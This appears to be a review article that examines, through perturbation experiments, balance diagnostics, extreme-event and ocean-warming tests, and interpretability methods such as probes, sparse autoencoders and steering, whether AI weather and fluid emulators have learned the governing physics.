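Weather models are the largest real-world test of what a network can learn about fluid flow from data alone. Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and most of their successors were trained on about 40 years of the ERA5 reanalysis, with no term for the governing equations in their loss. The equations still influence them indirectly, because ERA5 was produced with a physics-based model. The atmosphere is also unusually well suited to controlled experiments, because established theory predicts how it should respond to a patch of tropical heating, a low-pressure centre with no wind around it or a warmer ocean. An experimenter can make such a change, run the network and compare its output with the expected response, even if nothing similar happened in the training data.

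Much of the theory rests on two balances. In hydrostatic balance, the pressure at any height supports the weight of the air above, so a warm layer, which is less dense, is thicker than a cold one. In geostrophic balance, the force that pushes air towards low pressure nearly cancels the Coriolis force, the sideways deflection due to the Earth's rotation, so the wind blows along lines of equal pressure. This balance holds well for large weather systems outside the tropics but fails near the equator, where the horizontal Coriolis force vanishes.

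### A low with no wind around it

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran four such experiments on Pangu-Weather. They started from the average winter or summer atmosphere, which is smoother than any state in the training data. The network doesn't leave an average state unchanged, so they subtracted its drift at every step:

$$x_{t+1}=P(x_t)-\big[P(\bar x)-\bar x\big]+h.$$

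Here $P$ is one step of Pangu-Weather, $\bar x$ is the average state and $h$ is an added heating, which is zero in all but one experiment. If $x_t=\bar x$ and $h=0$, the step returns $\bar x$, so any later change comes from the disturbance. In all four experiments, the disturbance spread outwards at a realistic speed. Hakim and Masanam had expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevents it.

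The hardest of the four concerns geostrophic adjustment. The researchers lowered the 500 hPa pressure surface by 100 m over the western North Pacific, near 40°N, and left the wind, the temperature and every other level as they were. A low like this has no balancing wind, so the air should start to move towards it and then turn to the right. For a constant force $G$ per unit mass, with $u$ the speed along the force and $w$ the speed to its right,

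$$\dot u=G-fw,\qquad \dot w=fu,$$

where $f$ is the Coriolis parameter, about $9.4\times10^{-5}$ per second at 40°N. Air that starts at rest has $u=(G/f)\sin ft$ and $w=(G/f)(1-\cos ft)$, so its direction turns by the angle $ft/2$. It blows at right angles to the force, along the pressure contours, after about 9.3 hours. A Foucault pendulum at that latitude takes the same time to make a quarter turn, which is the yardstick that Hakim and Masanam use.

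| Time | Strongest wind | Height anomaly at the centre | Turning under a constant force | Wind direction in Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −100 m | None | At rest |
| 1 hour | About 5 m/s | −89 m | 10° | Towards the low |
| 3 hours | About 10 m/s | −74 m | 29° | Still inwards, but turned clockwise |
| 6 hours | | −58 m | 58° | Nearly along the contours |

The outputs come from three of Pangu-Weather's separate networks, yet they form a single physical sequence. The wind turned somewhat faster than the simple calculation gives. Some of the difference is expected, because air flowing into the low fills it, which weakens the inward force but not the Coriolis force. Hakim and Masanam did not run a solver from the same state, so it is unclear how much faster the wind should turn.

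The early stage is the most informative part of the result because Pangu-Weather first accelerated the air inwards, as the force law requires. A network that had learned only which winds usually accompany which pressure patterns could have gone straight to the balanced wind. When the same low was placed on the equator, the wind blew straight at the centre and turned much more slowly, which is also correct.

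The other experiments broadly agreed with theory. Steady heating of 0.1 K per day over the tropical western Pacific produced the expected pair of cyclonic gyres near the heating (the Matsuno–Gill response), and waves then spread into the middle latitudes over about 20 days. A dip in the 500 hPa surface at the start of the Pacific storm track grew into a chain of cyclones in winter and a much weaker one in summer. Low-pressure seeds in the tropical Atlantic became hurricanes if their pressure was at least about 5 hPa below normal. When the researchers removed all the water vapour, a seed that had previously grown into a hurricane died out, although the network contains no formula for the heat of condensation.

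These results count against a strict interpolation view, but they have limits. The seeds for the cyclone and hurricane experiments came from statistical patterns in ERA5, so their shapes resembled the training data even though the background did not. The agreement is also qualitative and covers only disturbances large enough to matter for the forecast. Selz and Craig tested Pangu-Weather for the butterfly effect and found that it responds incorrectly to tiny disturbances.

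### Balance over a longer forecast

Researchers can check balance relations in any forecast without a special experiment. They can calculate the geostrophic wind from the height of a pressure surface and compare it with the forecast wind. Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models*, did this for Pangu-Weather outside the tropics. The geostrophic wind and the remainder, the ageostrophic wind, were both too weak and weakened further between 12 hours and 5 days, so wind and height became less and less consistent with each other. This result doesn't contradict the adjustment experiment, because a network can respond to a large imbalance in the right direction and still lose accuracy through blurring. Blurring flattens the slopes of the height field, which weakens the geostrophic wind.

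*PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) extends the check to several models and ten days. The table shows how much more imbalance each forecast has than the ERA5 reanalysis. The target is zero, and a negative number means the forecast is closer to perfect balance than ERA5. HRES is the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and NeuralGCM is the hybrid that solves the large-scale equations.

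| Forecast | Geostrophic, 12 hours (m/s) | Geostrophic, 5 days (m/s) | Geostrophic, 10 days (m/s) | Hydrostatic, 10 days (m²/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.17 | −1.7 |
| NeuralGCM | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.50 | −11.9 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.95 | 1.74 | 1.76 | −12.3 |
| GraphCast | −0.25 | 0.40 | 2.08 | −19.5 |
| FuXi | 4.90 | 16.65 | 28.79 | −33.6 |

HRES and NeuralGCM kept nearly the right amount of geostrophic imbalance throughout. GraphCast did so for five days and then drifted, and FuXi's excess imbalance grew to the speed of a strong wind. In the hydrostatic column, every AI model is too close to perfect balance. The differences are small, equivalent to 1 to 3 m of height when divided by gravity, but a forecast that is more balanced than the real atmosphere has probably lost some real motion.

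Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremePhysBench*, compare each diagnostic with its value in ERA5 instead of with perfect balance. Across 820 heatwaves, cold spells, rainstorms and landfalling cyclones, they found that different models did best on different processes. For tropical cyclone Meari, two forecasts differed by at most 10% in each of 15 ordinary error scores but by 9.5 points out of 100 in their scores for physical structure. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) applies four balance checks to the regional model Bris and warns that together they are not a complete test of physical consistency.

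These diagnostics all describe the output. Wind and height are strongly correlated in ERA5, so a network could reproduce their balance as a statistical pattern without computing either variable from the other. Intervening on one variable tests more directly whether the network uses it to compute the other.

### Correcting one variable and watching the others

Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, ran four AI models forward for 60 days from 1 February 2023. After 30 days, a forecast no longer resembles the real weather. From then on, the researchers replaced the temperature every six hours with its true value from a reanalysis and let the models predict the wind and height. The design comes from a 1969 experiment by Jule Charney and colleagues, in which inserting correct temperatures into a physics-based model gradually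 brought its winds closer to their true values.

In the real atmosphere the correction spreads in steps. Hydrostatic balance gives the thickness of the layer between pressures $p_1$ and $p_2$ as

$$\Delta z=\frac{R\,T}{g}\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2},$$

where $T$ is its average temperature, $R$ is the gas constant for air and $g$ is gravity. Warming the air between 1000 and 500 hPa by 1 K raises the 500 hPa surface by about 20 m. The new height differences push on the air, and the wind adjusts. The table shows how much the errors at 500 hPa fell compared with an uncorrected run. A negative number means that the correction made things worse.

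| Model | Height error, four latitudes from 2°N to 60°N | East–west wind error, 2°N | East–west wind error, 14°N to 60°N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 66% to 82% | 52% | 33% or more |
| Prithvi WxC | 41% to 68% | 31% | 44% to 52% |
| FourCastNet V2 | 19% to 40% | 6% | 23% to 35% |
| GraphCast | −162% to 5% | −9% | −11% to 15% |

In three of the models, height improved after the temperature correction, usually by more than the wind did. The physics suggests this pattern, because temperature is linked to height directly and to wind through height. Correcting the winds instead also improved the temperature, on average over all levels, by 71% in Prithvi WxC, 69% in Aurora, 55% in FourCastNet V2 and 28% in GraphCast. Adding realistic errors to the inserted temperatures hardly changed the response of the three models that Diggikar and colleagues tested this way.

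Some of these gains could occur even if the models had learned no physics. Two unrelated weather states with the same variance differ by about $\sqrt2$ times as much as each typically differs from the average. A model whose forecast drifted from the wrong weather towards the seasonal average could therefore cut its error by up to $1-1/\sqrt2$, or 29%. The FourCastNet V2 wind results are mostly within that range, while those of Aurora and Prithvi WxC mostly exceed it. Even a larger gain could reflect a learned correlation between temperature and wind, since the inserted temperatures are real ones from the kind of data used to train the models.

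That explanation is harder to apply in the tropics, where geostrophic balance no longer links the two variables. Charney's group found that temperature could still determine the wind near the equator, but only if the temperatures were very accurate, and a later study with a better physics-based model found that the required accuracy was unrealistic. Diggikar and colleagues interpret the Aurora and Prithvi WxC results as support for Charney's original claim. The experiment used one run per model from one date, and no physics-based model went through the same protocol, so the correct size of the response is unknown.

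Inserting true temperatures at all 37 of GraphCast's levels caused the forecast to blow up, with winds of nearly 1,900 m/s near the South Pole. Leaving out the 11 highest levels prevented this and produced the figures in the table. ERA5 never combines true temperatures with unrelated winds. A solver would respond to that state with a burst of waves and then settle, but GraphCast had not learned this response for the upper atmosphere. Its corrections often worked outside the tropics, particularly from wind to temperature, but in the tropics they made both wind and temperature worse. The researchers conclude that GraphCast learned a mainly geostrophic scheme that doesn't carry over to the tropics.

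### Storms and records stronger than the training data

The governing equations apply to weak and strong storms alike, in every ocean. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural weather model can also generalize across storm strengths and ocean basins. A grey swan is a physically possible event too rare to appear in the record. The researchers trained several versions of FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data, one on data without Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones anywhere, and others on data without them only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. They tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

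All the versions forecast global weather about equally well, so their differences on strong storms did not appear in ordinary scores. The version trained without any strong storms could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately. The versions trained without strong storms from one ocean kept some skill there, evidently because they had learned from strong storms in other oceans.

A later study by the same group, *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found the same pattern in a real event. In April 2024, Dubai received about twice as much rain as in the region's heaviest event in the training data. GraphCast forecast the storm eight days ahead, while FuXi predicted it with too little rain. The researchers attributed GraphCast's success to learning from similar and stronger rainstorms in other regions, which they call translocation. They found no evidence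 that it had extrapolated from the region's earlier, weaker storms.

Transfer between regions means that a network responds to the air and not to the place, but it could still be interpolating between local situations collected from the whole globe. Its range would then end at the strongest storm anywhere in the training data, which is where FourCastNet's skill ended. A network that had learned the terms of the equations should do better. In a mature hurricane the pressure force roughly balances two other effects,

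$$\frac1\rho\frac{dp}{dr}=\frac{v^2}{r}+fv,$$

where $v$ is the wind speed, $r$ the distance from the centre and $\rho$ the air density. At 50 km from the centre and 20°N, an increase in wind from 49 m/s, the top of Category 2, to 70 m/s doubles the required pressure force, although the wind rises by only 43%. The relation itself is the same for both storms, so a network that had learned it from weak storms would not need examples of strong ones.

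*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhongwei Zhang, Sebastian Engelke and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test, using local records. It compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on heat, cold and wind that exceeded anything in the training years at the same location. HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors were larger for events that broke the record by more. Most of these records are not extreme by global standards, so perfect transfer between regions would have helped with many of them. The Dubai forecast therefore seems to be a favourable case of transfer rather than a typical one.

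The squared-error loss is also known to make models underestimate extremes, because it rewards forecasts close to the average. Tests of newer models that generate many possible forecasts can separate this effect from that of having too few examples of extremes. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on 178 tropical cyclones. For 41 storms in 2025, Google DeepMind's FGN gave better probabilistic forecasts of the storm's position than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in about 90% of cases. Both FGN and GenCast still forecast peak winds that were too weak.

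The training data probably explain part of this, because cyclone winds in ERA5 are too weak. Both models had further training on ECMWF's operational analyses, in which the winds are stronger, but their storms stayed close to ERA5's in strength. After Chalumeau and colleagues removed the difference in overall strength, the models reproduced the relation between wind and central pressure in the operational analyses. This suggests that the networks had learned how a storm's features relate to one another better than how strong a storm can become.

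Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used the gradients of a differentiable weather model to search for storms it could produce. They found small changes to the atmospheric state before Hurricane Fiona in 2022 that made the model turn Fiona west into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They also produced similar storms from four other Atlantic hurricanes. A model can therefore produce storms unlike those on record, but Dai and colleagues used a comparable search to find inputs that made their turbulence emulator fail. Only a solver run from the altered state can show whether a storm is physically possible or whether the search exploited a weakness in the model.

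### Warmer oceans

Climate experiments change the conditions that drive the atmosphere instead of its starting state. In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) compared eight AI models from six groups under the same protocol. The models trained on ERA5 from 1979 to 2014 (one used slightly different years), then simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024 with observed sea-surface temperatures as input. Carbon dioxide was not an input, because earlier models had used its steady rise to identify individual years.

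Under these familiar conditions, most of the AI models matched the average climate of ERA5 more closely than the physics-based model GFDL-CM4, which was not tuned to ERA5. The researchers then warmed the whole ocean surface by 2 K and by 4 K. No observations show the correct response to this warming, but physics-based models broadly agree that air over the ocean should warm by about as much as the water and that land should warm more.

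| Model | Air temperature after uniform ocean warming |
|---|---|
| GFDL-CM4 (physics-based) | Ocean air follows the water, and land warms more |
| NeuralGCM-HRD, DLESyM | Close to GFDL-CM4 |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | General warming, without the extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Too little warming over the ocean, and cooling over land |

Cooling over land is implausible. Two of the three models that predicted it, ACE2.1-ERA5 and MD-1.5, had also failed to reproduce the observed warming over land between 1981 and 2014. The third, cBottle-1.3, had matched that warming, so its good match to the training years did not indicate how it would respond to a warmer ocean. Several models fill in sea-surface temperatures over land with a value that stays fixed when the ocean warms. This might contribute to the cooling, but Henn and colleagues note that it doesn't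 account for the pattern, since ACE2.1-ERA5 uses no such filling and still cools the land.

NeuralGCM may do better because its solver supplies the large-scale dynamics at any temperature. In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) tested a version of it with the ocean warmed by 2 K and by 4 K. Air near the surface warmed by an average of 1.05 K per degree of ocean warming in physics-based models. In NeuralGCM it warmed by 0.97 K per degree in the 2 K test, but by only 0.75 K per degree in the 4 K test. NeuralGCM's rainfall rose by about 4.1% per degree, compared with 3.4% in the physics-based models. Chen and colleagues expected some shortfall in warming because NeuralGCM has no interactive land surface.

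NeuralGCM's solver didn't prevent errors in the upper atmosphere. The model cooled the tropical lower stratosphere far too much, and its southern jet stream moved towards the equator by 0.64° per degree of warming, whereas the physics-based models moved it 0.38° towards the pole. Over the past decades, the lower stratosphere cooled, mainly because of carbon dioxide and ozone loss, while the ocean surface warmed. NeuralGCM had neither carbon dioxide nor ozone as an input, so its learned part probably learned to predict a colder stratosphere from a warmer ocean.

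### Causes that change together

*Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) looked for errors of this kind in the record itself. Suppose that land warms by $aS+bC$, where $S$ is the warming of the ocean and $C$ is the rise in carbon dioxide. If both rose together, with $C=rS$, the record determines only the sum $a+br$. Any values of $a$ and $b$ that give the same sum fit the record equally well, much as many rules for the heat equation fitted the four waves in the training data. Warming the ocean in a model while holding $C$ fixed shows which values it has learned.

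In this experiment, ACE2-ERA5, an emulator that does receive carbon dioxide, produced realistic land warming when carbon dioxide rose as observed. When carbon dioxide was held fixed and the ocean warmed as observed, the land warming disappeared. Physics-based models kept about two thirds of their land warming (0.60 K of 0.90 K over 34 years), even with all outside influences other than the ocean fixed. ACE2-ERA5 had learned to link land warming directly to carbon dioxide, although most of that warming comes through the ocean. Most of the emulators that don't receive carbon dioxide made the opposite error and cooled the stratosphere, although nothing in their inputs should have caused it.

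A clearer case of memorisation involves the quasi-biennial oscillation, a cycle of about 28 months in which winds high above the equator switch from easterly to westerly and back. The atmosphere generates it internally, so ocean temperatures don't determine its timing. The winds in cBottle-1.3 had a correlation of 0.98 with observed winds over the training period, 1980 to 2014, but −0.1 from 2015 to 2024. The model uses the date and ocean temperatures to generate each snapshot independently, so it can't carry an oscillation forward in time. Baxter and colleagues infer that it had learned to retrieve the state of the stratosphere in each training year from that year's ocean pattern.

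By contrast, the same model's land temperatures still tracked observations after the training period. With the trend removed, their year-to-year correlation with observations was 0.78 in the training period and 0.87 afterwards, although the temperatures became too cold overall. Land temperature depends strongly on the ocean, which was among the model's inputs, and the oscillation doesn't. The network therefore learned a relationship that generalised for land temperature but memorised the oscillation.

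### Forced responses when variables are missing

Leaving the cause out of an emulator's inputs is a special case of a wider problem. In the earlier two-variable example, the data contained a slow variable $x$ but not the fast variable $y$ that affects it. If a steady outside force $F$ pushes $y$, then $y$ settles near $(cx+F)/d$, and $x$ receives an extra push of $bF/d$. An emulator given only $x$ may reproduce the undisturbed behaviour of $x$ well, but it has no input through which $F$ could act.

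Falasca (2025), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, studied a subtler version, in which the push acts on the variable that the emulator does receive. The basis is linear response theory. If $R_{kj}(\tau)$ is the average change in variable $k$ a time $\tau$ after a small kick to variable $j$, divided by the size of the kick, then a weak force $F_j(t)$ changes the average of variable $k$ by

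$$\delta\langle x_k(t)\rangle=\sum_j\int_0^t R_{kj}(\tau)\,F_j(t-\tau)\,d\tau.$$

An emulator with the right $R$ therefore responds correctly to every weak force, including forces that never occurred in training.

Falasca's test system has three variables, with random noise and the kind of quadratic terms that advection produces. The training run had ten million steps, so data was not scarce. A neural emulator trained on all three variables reproduced their statistics. It also correctly predicted how their mean and variance respond to sudden kicks and to a slowly growing force.

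In the second test, one variable was much slower than the other two, and the emulator trained only on the slow one, with noise representing the missing variables. Noise of constant strength gave the wrong statistics, and the variance hardly responded to a sudden perturbation. Noise whose strength depended on the state gave the right statistics, but the response to a perturbation still faded too slowly. An emulator can therefore match the behavior of an undisturbed system and still respond incorrectly to a perturbation, even with almost unlimited data.

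A three-variable system can't show how large this error is in a climate model, but real emulators have the same weakness. Falasca cites a study in which Senne Van Loon and colleagues warmed patches of the ocean in the emulator ACE2 and measured the effect on the radiation leaving the planet. ACE2 did not reproduce the relation between warming and radiation quantitatively. A later study did better on this problem, but Falasca regards that as a fix for one case.

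Averaging the slow variable over ten time steps before training brought the emulator's response close to the correct one, because it removed most of the memory caused by the missing variables. This worked because one variable was much slower than the others. The climate has no such clear gap between slow and fast motions, so Falasca recommends smaller models built around a chosen process, with the variables and averaging time selected to suit the question.

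## What the internal features of the networks show

The tests described so far all compare a network's output with what the equations require, and each covers only the states, forcings and parameters that someone thought to try. Two networks can agree on all of these and still calculate their answers differently. The rules for the heat equation, for example, agreed on four waves but disagreed on the eighth. Someone who could read the calculation itself would know what the network does with states nobody has tried. Researchers have attempted to read it by adapting tools developed for language models.

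### Features, probes and steering

A hidden layer of an emulator describes each location in the flow with a list of numbers, $h$. In GraphCast, the list has 512 entries at each of 40,962 points on a mesh around the globe. A single entry rarely means anything by itself. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) found that the best single entry detected tropical cyclones with a score of 0.01, where 1 is perfect.

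A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$h\approx b+\sum_k z_k d_k.$$

For GraphCast, the list has 4,096 directions $d_k$, and at most 32 of the weights $z_k$ can be nonzero at any point. Each direction is a feature, and $z_k$ measures how active it is there. The autoencoder learns only to reproduce $h$, so researchers then compare maps of $z_k$ with physical quantities to find out what each feature responds to. MacMillan and Ouellette's best feature detected cyclones with a score of 0.48.

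To build a linear probe, like the readouts for planetary orbits, the researcher first picks a quantity $q$, such as energy, and then fits weights $w$ so that $w\cdot h$ matches $q$.

Steering changes $h$ in the middle of a forecast, by adding a direction or by strengthening or removing a feature, and then lets the remaining layers run as usual. It is the only one of the three methods that tests whether a network uses the information it contains. Suppose a network predicts the decay of the wave with $k=4$ in the heat example. Its hidden layer holds the amplitude $a$ and its square $a^2$, and its output is $0.852\,a$. A probe can recover the wave's energy perfectly, because the energy is proportional to $a^2$. But overwriting $a^2$ doesn't change the prediction, because the output depends only on $a$.

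### Energy that a network contains but does not use

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, found this situation in real networks. They fitted a probe for a conserved quantity, then replaced the hidden layer's value along the probe's direction with the value from another state. If the network uses the quantity, its prediction should shift towards what the other state's value implies. They measured this shift with a correlation that is 0 when the prediction does not respond to the change and 1 when it follows it.

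For a pendulum, a probe recovered the energy with an $R^2$ of 1.00, but the correlation was −0.01. Poseidon, the pretrained model with 158 million weights, gave a similar result on Navier–Stokes flows, with an $R^2$ of 0.92 for the kinetic energy and a correlation of 0.06. When Liao and Cao trained a new output layer on the same internal features to compute a quantity that depends on the energy, the correlations rose to 0.97 and 0.85. The rise is unsurprising, since the new layer was trained only to compute that quantity.

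The result is no evidence against a learned equation. Over a short step, a pendulum with angle $\theta$ and angular speed $\omega$ moves to

$$\theta+\omega\,\Delta t,\qquad \omega-g\sin\theta\,\Delta t,$$

and the energy, $\tfrac12\omega^2-g\cos\theta$, appears in neither expression. A perfect solver doesn't use it either. In one case the network hardly built the quantity at all. On a wave equation, a probe for the energy in a network trained to predict the next state reached only 0.13.

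It is also hard to show that a network doesn't use its representation of energy, because it can hold several copies of a quantity, and overwriting one leaves the others intact. In the smaller systems, the rest of the network restored between 76% and 99.9% of a change within one step. Liao and Cao overwrote up to 16 directions at once in the pendulum network and saw no more effect than from overwriting random directions, so their conclusion is better supported there than for Poseidon.

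They also argue that measuring whether a network uses a quantity can predict generalisation where probes cannot. Probes recovered the relevant quantity from all twelve networks with an $R^2$ of 1.00, but six of the networks had learned a shortcut that failed on new data. Those six had an accuracy of 0.14 on the new data, against 1.00 for the others, and the measure of use separated the two groups. However, the task was built around a shortcut, and nobody has repeated the comparison on a fluid emulator.

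### Flow features in Walrus

Walrus, with 1.3 billion weights, is the largest general flow model that researchers have examined this way. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 22,528 features on the middle layer of Walrus, using two-dimensional shear flows, in which layers of fluid slide past each other and roll up into vortices. They ranked the features by how well each one's total activity tracked enstrophy, the total squared vorticity, over one simulation.

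The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. To estimate what chance would produce, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald shuffled the enstrophy values in time, and 99% of the correlations then fell below 0.30. About a tenth of the features exceeded that threshold, according to the paper's text (a figure caption gives 6%). A tenth is more than 2,000 features, whereas about 225 would be expected by chance. The researchers conclude that enstrophy doesn't single out the features that matter.

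The test is even weaker because friction makes the enstrophy of an unforced two-dimensional flow fall at every moment, and a rank correlation depends only on the order of the values. Any feature whose activity faded during the simulation would score close to 1, whatever it responded to.

The maps of the features were only partly consistent. Early in two simulations with different Reynolds numbers, the same ten features were active in similar places, such as the channels between vortices. This similarity mostly disappeared later, and in a third simulation the features showed little pattern. The researchers can't say whether Walrus lacks a stable representation or their method missed it, since they examined only one layer with one autoencoder and changed nothing inside the network.

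In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) changed a network's internal activity during a forecast. They averaged the activity of the last layer before the output over shear flows with vortices, subtracted the average over smooth shear flows, and called the difference a "vortex" direction. Subtracting this direction during a forecast removed vortices from a flow that had them, and adding it produced vortices in a smooth one. They also built a "diffusion" direction from flows whose dye spread at different rates, and a "speed" direction from the same flow sampled at two frame rates. Adding the speed direction made vortices form earlier.

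They then tried the shear-flow directions on other systems:

| System | Direction | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid heated from below | Vortex | Convection starts earlier and grows larger |
| Two compressible gases | Vortex | More and larger swirls, mainly along shock fronts |
| Two compressible gases | Speed | Shock fronts move faster |
| Reacting chemicals | Vortex | Moving spots turn into spirals |

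Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect in the two fluids. The transfer depended on first averaging the direction over space. When the researchers instead kept its spatial pattern, adding the direction and subtracting it both strengthened the convection.

Their main checks were reversing the edit's sign, varying its strength, and comparing the averaged and unaveraged directions. Reversing the sign matters because Walrus predicts changes in the flow, so an edit that merely suppressed those changes would also have kept a smooth flow smooth. But none of these checks tests the effect of a random edit of the same size.

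Fear and colleagues read the results as evidence of general physical concepts. The faster shock fronts support this reading, since a shock front looks nothing like a shear layer. The chemical result is evidence against it. The reaction has no fluid velocity, so it has no vorticity to increase, and a direction that makes spirals there may encode what rotation looks like instead of what causes it. The researchers themselves ask whether steering alters the physics or only the appearance of the output. When a flow was far from forming vortices, the steering needed to create one badly distorted the velocity and pressure.

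Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, tested steering on a simpler flow, the wake behind a cylinder. They looked for pairs of features that oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, like $x$ and $y$ in the three-variable wake model, and rotated each pair to shift the vortex shedding in time. This cut the error against a time-shifted target by 26.1%, compared with 16.0% for principal components and 4.1% for the raw hidden activations. Scaling the features instead either had no effect or ruined the forecast. The network's wake therefore behaves internally like an oscillator, but any periodic motion, including a looped recording, has such a pair.

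### The terms of the equation in physics-informed networks

The clearest search for an equation's terms inside a network was done in networks trained on the equation. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) studied 36 physics-informed networks, three for each of 12 one-dimensional equations. They asked whether the hidden layers contain quantities such as $u\,\partial_xu$ and $\nu\,\partial_{xx}u$, which they calculated from separate reference solutions.

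The researchers rejected shuffling as a baseline because it destroys smoothness, so nearly any smooth quantity passes the test. Instead, they compared each result with null networks, which were either untrained or trained on other equations. For the heat equation, this comparison eliminated most of the apparent findings, because the null networks encoded the solution's slope and curvature about as well as the trained network did.

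After developing the method, they recorded five predictions and the rules for scoring them before training networks on three new equations. All five predictions held. The table gives the $R^2$ of a linear probe on the last hidden layer. The null column gives the 95th percentile for null networks, and the last column uses a formula that receives only position, time and the network's output.

| Equation | Term | Trained network | Null networks | Output only |
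|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | Advection | 0.993 | 0.558 | 0.84 |
| Burgers | Diffusion | 0.991 | 0.149 | 0.36 |
| Modified Burgers | Advection | 0.996 | 0.819 | 0.81 |
| Modified Burgers | Diffusion | 0.988 | 0.616 | 0.58 |
| Advection–diffusion | Advection | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.96 |
| Advection–diffusion | Diffusion | 0.998 | 0.224 | 0.70 |

The diffusion terms are the stronger evidence, because the output alone gives a poor estimate of them. But none of the null networks had learned the same solution from data without the equation, so the comparison can't show whether the terms come from training on the equation or from fitting a solution with those curves in it.

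Removing features gave mixed evidence on whether the networks use the ones that match the quantities tested. When the researchers removed the feature that best matched a quantity, 48–49% of the change in the solution fell in the fifth of the domain where that quantity was largest, compared with 21–26% for control features that changed the solution by the same amount overall. The effect on the equation's residual varied between equations. For the heat and Schrödinger equations, removing a matching feature from the fourth layer left the residual 2.2 and 3.4 times as large as removing a control did. For the Fisher equation, it left the residual only about a tenth as large, so the network for that equation relied more on features that didn't resemble the quantities tested.

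Networks that failed to solve their equation mostly lacked its structure. One of them, for a wave moving at speed 30, had a feature that correlated at 0.96 with $x-30t$, the coordinate that moves with the wave. But the correlation fell to −0.04 once Patil and colleagues removed the effect of time, so the feature was tracking time.

Results from even the successful networks can't settle whether an emulator learns the equation, because each physics-informed network represents only one flow. Its hidden layer describes how the equation's terms vary across that solution and contains no rule for advancing another flow in time.

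### Storms and the mesh in GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette used an autoencoder to find features in GraphCast, which advances any state it receives. They found features for tropical cyclones, long bands of moist air and daily heating, and one that follows Arctic sea ice, which is not among the model's inputs. But sea ice follows the seasons, and GraphCast receives the time of year. They present the match with sea ice only as a correlation. An untrained copy of GraphCast also had features with daily and yearly cycles, so those cycles come partly from the weather data.

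MacMillan and Ouellette tested the cyclone feature on Hurricane Ida in 2021 by strengthening or weakening it by up to 50% at every step of a ten-day forecast. The storm strengthened or weakened with the feature but kept roughly the same track. For moderate changes, the wind around the eye stayed in balance with the pressure, but the strongest setting produced an unphysical, runaway storm. The balance might show that the feature represents a whole physical storm. MacMillan and Ouellette leave open the possibility that the later layers simply pulled the edited state back towards familiar ones.

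Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, added matched controls. In GraphCast's forecasts of seven fast-growing storms, they reduced a feature associated with either convection or low-level rotation to its usual level on storm-free days. The storms' central pressure then fell less, by a median of 2.5 hPa for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the rotation feature. Doing the same to features that are active equally often but have no link to storms changed the fall by less than 0.1 hPa, which shows that GraphCast does use the two features to deepen storms.

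Strengthening the convection feature cut the pressure error by a median of 51%, but only when the best setting for each storm was chosen in hindsight. When each storm's setting was chosen using the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hPa, worse than the 6.4 hPa of the unmodified forecast. The rotation feature achieved 2.5 hPa on the same test, though a simple statistical correction did slightly better, at 2.3 hPa.

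Their most useful finding is a feature with no meteorological meaning. It is active at the same mesh points whatever the weather, even when the researchers rotate the whole atmosphere eastwards. Removing it raised the error in two-day forecasts of the 500 hPa surface's height by 19%, while removing a feature that is fixed over land and covers a similar area had almost no effect. Only some of GraphCast's mesh points have long-range links, so the feature might help to carry information between regions, but a first test found no sign of this.

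A solver also stores numbers that describe its grid rather than the fluid, and it would fail without them. A feature like this one therefore isn't evidence against the network having learned an equation, but it shows that matching features to known physical quantities can miss part of the network's calculation.

### Decoding a forecast layer by layer

Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, examined the hidden states of GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather without extracting features. They passed the state after each layer to the network's own final stage, which turns hidden numbers back into weather maps. Layers may store the same information in different arrangements, so they first used a fitted linear conversion to translate each state into the form that the final stage expects.

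Even with all the processing layers skipped, the maps were a forecast. In GraphCast, the error for most variables was 30–70% of the error from assuming no change, and the predicted change in the 500 hPa height had a correlation of 0.82 with the full model's. Distant points have not yet exchanged any information at that stage, so the network apparently uses the two successive atmospheric states it has at each place to shift the large waves along.

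The later layers improved the forecast almost steadily, correcting large scales first and then small ones. Large-scale winds were close to geostrophic balance from the start, while the smaller scales came into balance gradually. The three networks showed these patterns despite very different designs, so Beylich and colleagues suggest that they may share an underlying representation of the atmosphere.

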